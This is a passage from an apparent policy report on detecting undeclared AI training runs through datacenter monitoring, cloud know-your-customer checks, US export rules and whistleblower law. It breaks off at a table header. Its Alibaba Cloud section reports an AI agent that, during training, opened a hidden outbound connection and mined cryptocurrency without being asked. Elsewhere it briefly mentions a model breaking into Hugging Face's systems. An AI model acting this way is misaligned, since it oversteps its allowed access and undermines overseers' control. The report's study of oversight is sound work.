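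Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that a job is training, so an operator can also reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for an alarm. Cutting them to about 10 in the original example would require a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one-thirtieth of the measured rate. The classifier would almost certainly miss more real violations at that setting. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every run, and a provider to prefer fewer to avoid accusing its customers.

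After an alarm, a reviewer has to find out whether it is real. They could begin with the declaration and the invoice, then look for evidence that the classifier did not use. If the customer declared a chatbot service, requests should arrive from outside and rise and fall with the time of day. The reviewer could ask the engineers who keep the job running how it behaves when a server fails. The reviewer could also ask the customer for an explanation, which Heim and colleagues compare to banks asking about suspicious payments. If this review cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, about 15 false alarms and 9 true ones would remain.

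| Method | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all 10,000 jobs | 306 | 10 | 3% |
| Classifier on the 200 largest jobs | 6 | 10 | 63% |
| Classifier on all jobs, then human review | 15 | 9 | 37% |

The figures for the 200 largest jobs and for human review are invented for illustration. At half a working day per alarm, 316 alarms would take one person 158 working days. A reviewer who only rechecks the power readings that set off the alarm will tend to repeat the classifier's mistake. Reviewers may also become careless when nearly every alarm they see is false. It would make sense to filter by size first and have reviewers check only what remains.

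The calculation also treats the error rate as errors per job, although Rahman and Tajdari measured errors per 30-second stretch. A 30-day job contains 86,400 such stretches, so if one suspicious stretch were enough for an alarm, practically every honest job would cause one. An operator would have to wait for a long series of suspicious stretches, which could bring the error rate per job far below 3% if the mistakes are scattered at random. Waiting longer would not help much if some honest jobs resemble training all the time, as certain scientific simulations might.

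### A firewall alert at Alibaba Cloud

Infrastructure monitoring has already exposed a serious problem during AI training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. The cloud service's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

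The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The developers then compared the alert times with system telemetry and the model's reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one case it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had also used some GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

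The developers' usual measures of training progress had not revealed any of this, so the case is good evidence that infrastructure monitoring can catch what a training team misses. But everyone involved already knew about the training, and the alerts concerned what the model did during it, so the firewall did not discover a secret run. A mining program keeps GPUs busy, as training does, so a facility engineer watching the power might have noticed nothing.

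The alerts were also not enough to explain what had happened. Only the model's developers had the records needed to connect the traffic to the agent, and they had good reason to find the cause. A team with something to hide could have blamed a break-in, and security staff without access to the training records would have struggled to disprove that.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's inquiry into an Israeli military customer is a better test of what a provider can learn about a customer that does not want to share information. The inquiry concerned stored data rather than AI training, but here too the investigators could see business records and not content. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Decoder, leaked Microsoft documents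 mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's report, with technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, from September 2025, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the investigators had worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's content. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then shut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

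So business records were enough for a provider to act against a major government customer. But the investigators knew what to look for because journalists had told them. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company couldn't get because of its privacy commitments to customers. The records could show that a customer was storing an unusual amount of data in a particular country, but the claim that the data were phone calls came from people who knew what the project was for. Someone investigating a suspected training run would probably also have good figures for chips and hours but need someone from the project to explain them.

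The action also had a limited effect, because a provider can cut off a customer's access only to its own machines. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, public reports at the time suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud service.

Relying on local staff, who might have known more, was a further difficulty. In May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that Azure had been used to harm people in Gaza. Arab News, relaying the Guardian, reports that this conclusion was understood to rest on assurances from Microsoft's employees in Israel. Senior executives in the United States later began to doubt what those employees had told them, and wondered whether some had concealed information for the military because they felt more loyal to their country than to the company.

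These are second-hand reports of suspicions, and Microsoft's final summary contains no finding that any employee concealed anything. According to the summary, the company is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A clearance can give an employee access to a sensitive project and forbid them from telling their employer's head office about it. Microsoft has also added a section to its internal reporting system where any employee can raise a concern, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops its technology or how customers use it.

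## Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

Microsoft knew which customer it was investigating, but a tenant can also rent chips through a company created for the purpose, so that even accurate billing records show that company's name instead of the tenant's. The usual defense is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider must establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The practice comes from banking, where governments require it mainly to make money laundering harder.

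Each part of the duty needs different evidence. To check identity, the provider confirms that the company exists and that the person signing the contract can act for it. Shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, pass this test easily, so the provider also has to check ownership by tracing the shareholders, sometimes through several holding companies, to whoever is in control. To check intended use, the provider relies on the customer's own account of what it will do with the chips, and can do little more than judge whether that account is plausible. Monitoring lasts as long as the contract, because a customer can change owners or start renting its chips to someone else. The provider may also have to report what it finds to a government.

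Know-your-customer checks cover only a cloud provider's customers, so they do little about a company that trains on its own machines. In a state project, the government could supply whatever documents the provider asks for.

### What researchers wanted providers to do

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, since a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and to revise it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough expertise to run the scheme, and would have to persuade other countries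 to adopt similar rules.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 and gave compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect AI models and their own machines from theft and sabotage. As record keepers, they store customer information that a government may need. As verifiers, they check whether customers are doing what they declared, and as enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

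Different employees would carry out these roles, and their duties can conflict. Cybersecurity staff protect a customer's model partly by preventing anyone at the provider from opening it, but this also prevents a compliance analyst from verifying what the customer has trained. Record keeping is probably the easiest role, since a provider already needs accurate records for billing. Cutting off a customer is technically simple, but someone senior has to be willing to lose the revenue.

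### How US law came to cover rented chips

Until recently, American export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

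In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, and the department had not finalized it when the government rescinded that order a year later.

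Congress has been working on a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill as upcoming legislation.

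BIS has meanwhile used its existing powers. In January 2026, it began to consider license applications case by case for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Among other conditions, the buyer has to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, so a datacenter in China may now have to check its customers on behalf of the American government. BIS also requires applicants to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

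A much wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. It requires a license to send or transfer advanced AI chips to an overseas datacenter if the sender has "knowledge" that the datacenter will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or whose ultimate parent is. Datacenters and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from those places.

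US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when people deliberately ignore or avoid the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by telling sales staff not to ask questions. What a billing clerk or network engineer notices may count against the company. This gives managers a good reason to collect such observations, but it may also tempt them to keep awkward facts out of writing.

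The rule depends on what the sender knows at the time of the transaction, but it also covers later changes in how the chips are used, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a datacenter bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then starts providing significant compute to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the new use. Datacenters that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a license risk losing access to further exports. It is therefore too early to tell how well the licensing works.

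The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements.

The EU's AI Act places its obligations for general-purpose models on the developer, not the cloud provider. Sanctions law in the EU and the United Kingdom restricts dealings with listed people and companies, so providers there have reason to screen customers' names. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for services such as internet access, which can help identify a user but doesn't show what a training run is for.

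### How small a cluster the rule covers

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, engineers multiply its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format. For the H100's 16-bit format, this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, about an earlier rule that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. That also works out at 15,800 TPP per chip. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. At about 36,000 TPP each, some 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough, filling fewer than five racks of the size used at Fairwater.

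At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the point at which California's law begins to apply. Reaching that total in 90 days would take about 43 times as many chips. The American export threshold is closer to the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which 760 H100s would pass in less than six weeks.

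A threshold in TPP is also easier for staff to apply than one in operations. TPP measures the capacity a customer can use, which is normally in the contract. A salesperson can therefore compare it with the limit before the job starts, without estimating utilization or adding up a model's earlier training.

To keep providers from staying below the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities networked to share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Ten unconnected sites could apparently each provide 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without a license. They would be poorly suited to one large training run, but they could handle a great deal of inference.

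Whether this rule applies depends mainly on who the customer is and very little on how dangerous the model is. A Chinese company needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s for weather forecasting, but the rule does not cover an American laboratory that rents 100,000 chips in Texas to train a dangerous model. BIS gives security reasons for the rule, including the risk that advanced models could help a hostile country develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But it uses a company's nationality as a rough proxy for that risk, and a provider can check nationality much more easily than a model's abilities.

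The one exception based on use is that commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, do not need a license. A social media company may well train both recommenders and language models, and the same chips can usually do either. To apply the exception, a provider has to rely on the customer's word or on the indirect evidence staff use to tell workloads apart. That evidence is weaker here than in the experiment by Rahman and Tajdari, because both workloads are training.

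### A check from the first call to the last invoice

Suppose Meridian, an invented company registered in Singapore, asks a Malaysian datacenter for 2,000 H100s for six months. It says it will run a customer service chatbot. The request comes to about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

A salesperson takes the call and writes down the company's name, the number of chips, the dates and the purpose. If the company's representative mentions that engineers in Shenzhen will be logging in, the salesperson has to decide whether to record it. The salesperson may earn a commission only if the sale goes through.

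A compliance analyst then looks up Meridian in the company register, checks the directors' identity documents and compares their names with sanctions and export-control lists. Most of this work is clerical. The difficult cases are partial matches, for example when a director shares a common Chinese name with someone on a list and the documents spell it differently.

The analyst, or an outside lawyer, next traces the ownership. Suppose a Singaporean founder holds 45% of Meridian, an investment fund in Shanghai holds 35%, and a company in the British Virgin Islands holds the remaining 20% and will not name its owner. On paper, Meridian has no Chinese parent, but if the fund controls the Virgin Islands company, it has a 55% majority. The analyst could accept a letter from Meridian's lawyers, demand the missing name, or recommend refusing the contract, and careful analysts might well disagree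 about which to do. Even before the November rule, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was advising exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users.

A technical specialist considers whether the hardware fits the intended use. A chatbot for a few retailers would hardly need 2,000 H100s or the very fast network that large-scale training requires. The specialist should also ask whether Meridian will use the chips itself. If Meridian plans to rent them to others, the real customers are companies the provider has never met. According to ABC News, overseas datacenters that serve companies from the listed countries must now identify their end users, so Meridian's name alone would not be enough.

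The head of compliance, usually with an export lawyer, decides whether to approve the contract, apply for a license or refuse. A sales director who has already promised the revenue to the board may also attend the meeting.

After the job starts, employees outside the compliance department see most of the new evidence. A billing clerk notices that a company in Hangzhou has started paying Meridian's invoices. An account manager receives a request for another 4,000 chips, or a network engineer sees that nearly all the logins come from one Chinese city. These facts don't prove a violation, and an employee who doesn't know what Meridian promised would see nothing odd in them. It would help to give staff a short summary of the approved terms that lists the end user, the paying company, the maximum number of chips and any license number. They could then report any difference to the analyst, who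 would reopen the file.

This makes KYC useful to staff acting as a check on AI training, even though it doesn't show what a model can do. A billing clerk with the summary can recognize a likely violation of the November rule without reading any code. That rule is easier for infrastructure staff to apply than any other in force for large training runs. But the government normally learns what the clerk noticed only if the compliance department decides to report it.

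### Objections and replies

Privacy is a weaker objection to KYC than to inspecting workloads, because the provider collects facts about a company without opening its data. The provider can also limit the full check to customers above a threshold, which exempts students and small businesses. Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. Microsoft and Google rent compute to AI developers and also build their own models, so a customer that explains its training plans in detail may be giving them to a competitor. A provider could restrict the answers to a separate compliance team, but the customer would have to trust that the separation is real.

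The direct cost of these checks is small for contracts of this size. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $13.3 million a year. A hundred hours of an analyst's time at $100 an hour would add $10,000, or less than 0.1%. Losing customers costs far more. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, some datacenter operators with Chinese tenants now want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and lenders have frozen financing for connected projects. Small providers with one or two large tenants will probably suffer most.

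Customers may also move to countries with laxer rules. The November rule limits this by applying to covered chips wherever they are. A Brazilian or Malaysian provider that has never done business in the United States still needs a license to use them. Morrison Foerster notes that the control still applies when a covered chip is put inside a foreign-made server. BIS is also threatening to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's ministries, which have been consulting affected companies, said they "do not condone" using links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

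A Chinese developer that fails a KYC check may still get compute in two other ways. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build datacenters in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule leaves this gap because it concerns overseas datacenters, whereas the abandoned 2024 approach started with American providers. A company can also smuggle chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The estimate draws partly on private sources, and some of the public trade figures behind it include ordinary servers.

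The most serious objection is that providers would be policing the customers who pay them, as Oracle would be with OpenAI. Requiring reports to a government helps, because the provider no longer decides alone what happens to the customer, and auditors can later compare the provider's files with its invoices. But if a provider is fined heavily for each violation it misses and not for unnecessary reports, it will tend to report every doubtful customer, and officials may not have time to find the important cases.

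A cloud provider that uses its own chips is even harder to police. Heim and colleagues' concern about firms that label their use as internal applies fully to KYC, since an internal research team has a known identity and owner and would pass every check. The only useful question is what the team intends to do, and the people with the authority to ask are the company's own executives.

Chip sellers have also begun to screen their customers. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This test is crude, because a provider with 100,000 H100s could earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese tenants and still pass. If revenue roughly follows the number of chips, those tenants would be using about 49,000 of them, more than enough for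 a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. The federal threshold is about one sixty-fourth of that.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has become the main test of how much a seller can learn about a customer. The company rents computing power to Chinese companies from datacenters in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News. American authorities also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Sending the chips to China without a license would have broken export law, but renting them out from Malaysia was apparently legal under opinions BIS issued in 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule contains contestable statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so the government may not accept that all of them were lawful.

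The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, while American agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out on-site checks and interviewed a senior executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore police found no offense, but inquiries continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

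Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that investigators debunked the smuggling claims. The allegation remains unproved, but the Justice Department has not closed its case, and an inspection can establish only that the chips are in place on the day of the visit.

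Megaspeed's ownership reveals more about KYC than the dispute over smuggling does. An identity check would have found a real company in Singapore. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a complex web of companies connecting it to past investment by the Chinese state. A diligent analyst might have found at least part of this web before the first sale, but it would have been less clear how to respond. Past investment doesn't prove present control, and a company with Chinese investors can still have its headquarters and ultimate parent elsewhere.

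Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the date on which Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even at $100,000 per chip, a high estimate, that would be nearly 7,900 chips, about ten times the number of H100s at which the new rule begins to apply. Nvidia's chips often reach datacenters inside servers made by other companies, so a ban by Nvidia may have little effect unless server makers and distributors enforce it too. Each of these companies sees only its own sales, but the datacenter's technicians, who unpack the servers and record their serial numbers, could know the total.

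The case also shows the pressure a compliance department can face. ABC News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nanos and colleagues report that he has since returned. The resignation is not evidence that these ties affected any sale. But an analyst would find it much harder to raise doubts about a customer if someone there were close to the analyst's own chief executive.

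The government's response has been faster and broader than any single customer check. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Such measures may reduce how many chips Chinese companies can rent, but they also affect honest datacenter operators, and they don't require anyone to identify a particular training run.

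For a training run on machines already in place, the evidence would still have to come from people at the site or in its offices. A technician in Malaysia might see servers leave the building at night, or a billing clerk might notice that a tenant's real customer is in Shanghai. Either would first have to tell an employer that profits from the arrangement. If the employer did nothing, the authority most interested in the information would be a foreign government agency.

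## Whistleblower law and who it protects

A whistleblower is a person who deliberately discloses wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work. Workers who take a concern to a government agency may lose their jobs for it, and how much the law helps them depends on where they work, who employs them and what they report. Legislators wrote the newest American protections for AI whistleblowers mainly for the staff of AI developers, but many of the people who run the machines work for other employers.

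### Duties, rights, protection and rewards

A duty to report requires a person or company to tell an authority about certain events and penalizes them if they don't. A right to report means an authority will accept the information. Protection from retaliation forbids an employer from firing or otherwise punishing someone for reporting. A reward pays the person for useful information, usually out of the resulting fine. People can have one of these without the others. For example, New York's attorney general accepts anonymous tips from any worker with inside knowledge, but that does not by itself stop an employer from firing the worker who sent one.

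AI laws put the duties on developers. From January 2027, a developer covered by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. Companies that only host other developers' models do not count as frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Oracle would therefore not have to report an incident involving a model that OpenAI trained on Oracle's chips.

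Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the bill covers and would have to send the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The duty to report would again fall on the model's developer, and apparently not on the company that runs the chips or on its staff.

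Public companies, including compute providers such as Oracle and Microsoft, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. But a provider could reasonably conclude that the rule does not apply to a paying customer's secret training run, because the run is not a break-in.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of some other law. That works well in banking, which already has detailed rules, but few rules govern AI training. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection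 Right On Its First Try*).

Sayidali and colleagues use the example of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it protects only government employees. Federal protections for private workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegality, though New York is an exception.

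A danger standard would probably help researchers more than infrastructure staff. Researchers may have test results showing what a model can do, while the chip counts and power readings that infrastructure staff have seldom show a specific danger. Exceptions include a reliability engineer who watches a job continue after an order to stop it. But for most infrastructure staff, protection will depend on a clear rule that they can see someone breaking, such as a limit on chips or a requirement to declare every cluster.

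### California

A general law protects employees in every industry, and SB 53 adds protection for some employees of frontier developers. The added protection covers reports of danger as well as illegality, but only for a "covered employee". California *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include unauthorized access to model weights that causes injury or loss of property.

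Nobody knows yet how many infrastructure staff SB 53 protects, and a court may have to decide. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a broad reading that covers anyone who works on information security, because they help keep intruders away from the model weights. It also describes a narrow reading that covers only the safety team, or even just the members who deal with catastrophic risks. A developer's cybersecurity staff therefore have a fair argument that the law covers them, but an engineer who maintains the cooling probably doesn't.

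The employer also has to be a frontier developer. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI. This part of the law does not bind a company that only operates chips for such a developer, even if its staff work closely with the developer's machines.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to escape control, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot estimate such harm in advance. The definition excludes lawful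 activity of the federal government, so an engineer on a lawful federal project could not rely on it.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. Every month they must update the person who made the report, and every quarter they must share the reports with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Even so, if only a few dozen people can use the channel, a company can often guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying to find out.

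The rules for a lawsuit favor the employee. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is less than 0.002% of yearly revenue for a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million. Other violations of SB 53 can bring fines of $1 million each.

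Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, a general law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. This includes violations of SB 53 itself, such as a developer publishing a false statement about its safety framework. But section 1102.5 covers only employees, so it does not protect a self-employed network engineer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

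Both protections also require an employment contract under California law. Fairwater is in Wisconsin and the Stargate campus at Abilene is in Texas, so most of their staff probably have neither protection. Texas has a whistleblower statute, but it protects only public employees.

Critics wanted stronger protections than SB 53 provides. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A protected report may also lead to no action. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a dangerous training run breaks no law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

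### New York

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Legislators removed the one in an early version of the bill, according to MultiState. The final act instead requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Critical safety incidents involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer, so the mechanism is of little use for reporting an undeclared training run.

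New York protects workers under an older statute, reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. An amendment that took effect in 2022 extended the law to former employees and to individual independent contractors who have no employees. This coverage sets New York apart from many other states, according to Dorsey's *New Whistleblower Protections for NY Employees* (2022). The amendment also removed the need to prove an actual violation, so a reasonable belief is now enough. Workers can also report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

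However, the statute has a serious gap for datacenter staff. It protects reports about an "activity, policy or practice of the employer", but in a rented datacenter the suspicious activity is usually a customer's. An engineer who reports the provider for knowingly helping to hide a training run has a stronger claim to protection than one who reports only the customer.

Before going to a public body, the worker must normally tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This can ruin an investigation, since a violator with a few days' warning can stop the job and delete the records. But the statute lets the worker skip the supervisor if there is an imminent and serious danger, or if the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or already knows and will do nothing.

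Under New York law, a worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. The court can order reinstatement, lost wages, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for malicious or willful conduct, punitive damages. Retaliation includes threatening to report a worker or the worker's family to the immigration authorities. Such a rule might matter at a site like Abilene, where an electrician said undocumented workers were afraid to speak, but the law does not apply there.

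In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Any worker with relevant inside knowledge can file, and can do so anonymously, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An electrician working for a contractor could therefore use the portal as easily as a researcher. But the portal does not change section 740, so an electrician whose employer identifies them as the source would still have to meet that statute's terms to be protected.

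The attorney general has since created a unit to enforce AI laws, including the RAISE Act. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring in November and must also handle online scams and privacy. To act on a tip about chips in the wrong hall, it would need someone who understands why that matters.

### The European Union

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum protections that EU member states must put into national law. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act.

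The EU directive suits datacenters better than the American laws because it protects far more people. The consolidated text (European Union, 2024) lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, a report can also concern an organization that the person only deals with through work. A cooling contractor's employee can therefore report the datacenter's tenant, which New York's statute may not allow.

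Under the directive, people can report inside the organization or go straight to a public authority. They can go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act in time. If a person who reported is punished and goes to court, the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for the punishment. The directive also protects colleagues who help with a report, relatives who might face retaliation at work, and companies connected to the person who reports.

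The directive's weakness is that it has no general protection for people who report dangers that break no law. It protects reports of breaches, which include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A technician would therefore need reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had broken the AI Act, for example by not notifying the Commission of a large model, and work in the machine hall would rarely provide those grounds.

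### Proposals in Congress

A federal law would matter most in states such as Texas. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and it went to the health and labor committee. The bill would protect reports of AI-related violations and security vulnerabilities, and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals.

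Descriptions of the bill differ on contractors. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists independent contractors among the people the bill would cover. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute their inclusion to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Either way, the wording will need care, because a self-employed technician and an employee of a maintenance firm are both "contractors" to a datacenter but have different employers.

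The amendment has a better chance of passing than the original bill because Congress passes a defense bill every year. The defense bill was apparently still unfinished in October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged additions to it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

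Congress has a precedent for protecting contractors' staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also protects employees of those companies' private contractors. An employee of a firm that maintains Oracle's machines might already have this protection, but only for reporting fraud or a violation of securities rules.

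### A technician and an undeclared cluster

Suppose a maintenance firm sends a technician to a datacenter that several tenants share. The site's declared inventory lists hall 6 as empty, but she finds 4,000 H100s running there. At 40% utilization, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 73 days. She doesn't know who owns the chips or what they are used for.

Whether she has discovered a violation depends on what requires the inventory. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require a datacenter to list its clusters. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing frontier models in the state, but the statement covers owners and contacts, not machines. If only the site's contract or insurance policy requires the inventory, omitting the cluster probably breaks no public law. If a license or a future statute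 requires the inventory, she can report the omission itself. The table covers cases where she has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

| Law | Does it protect her? | What she could report | Where she could report it |
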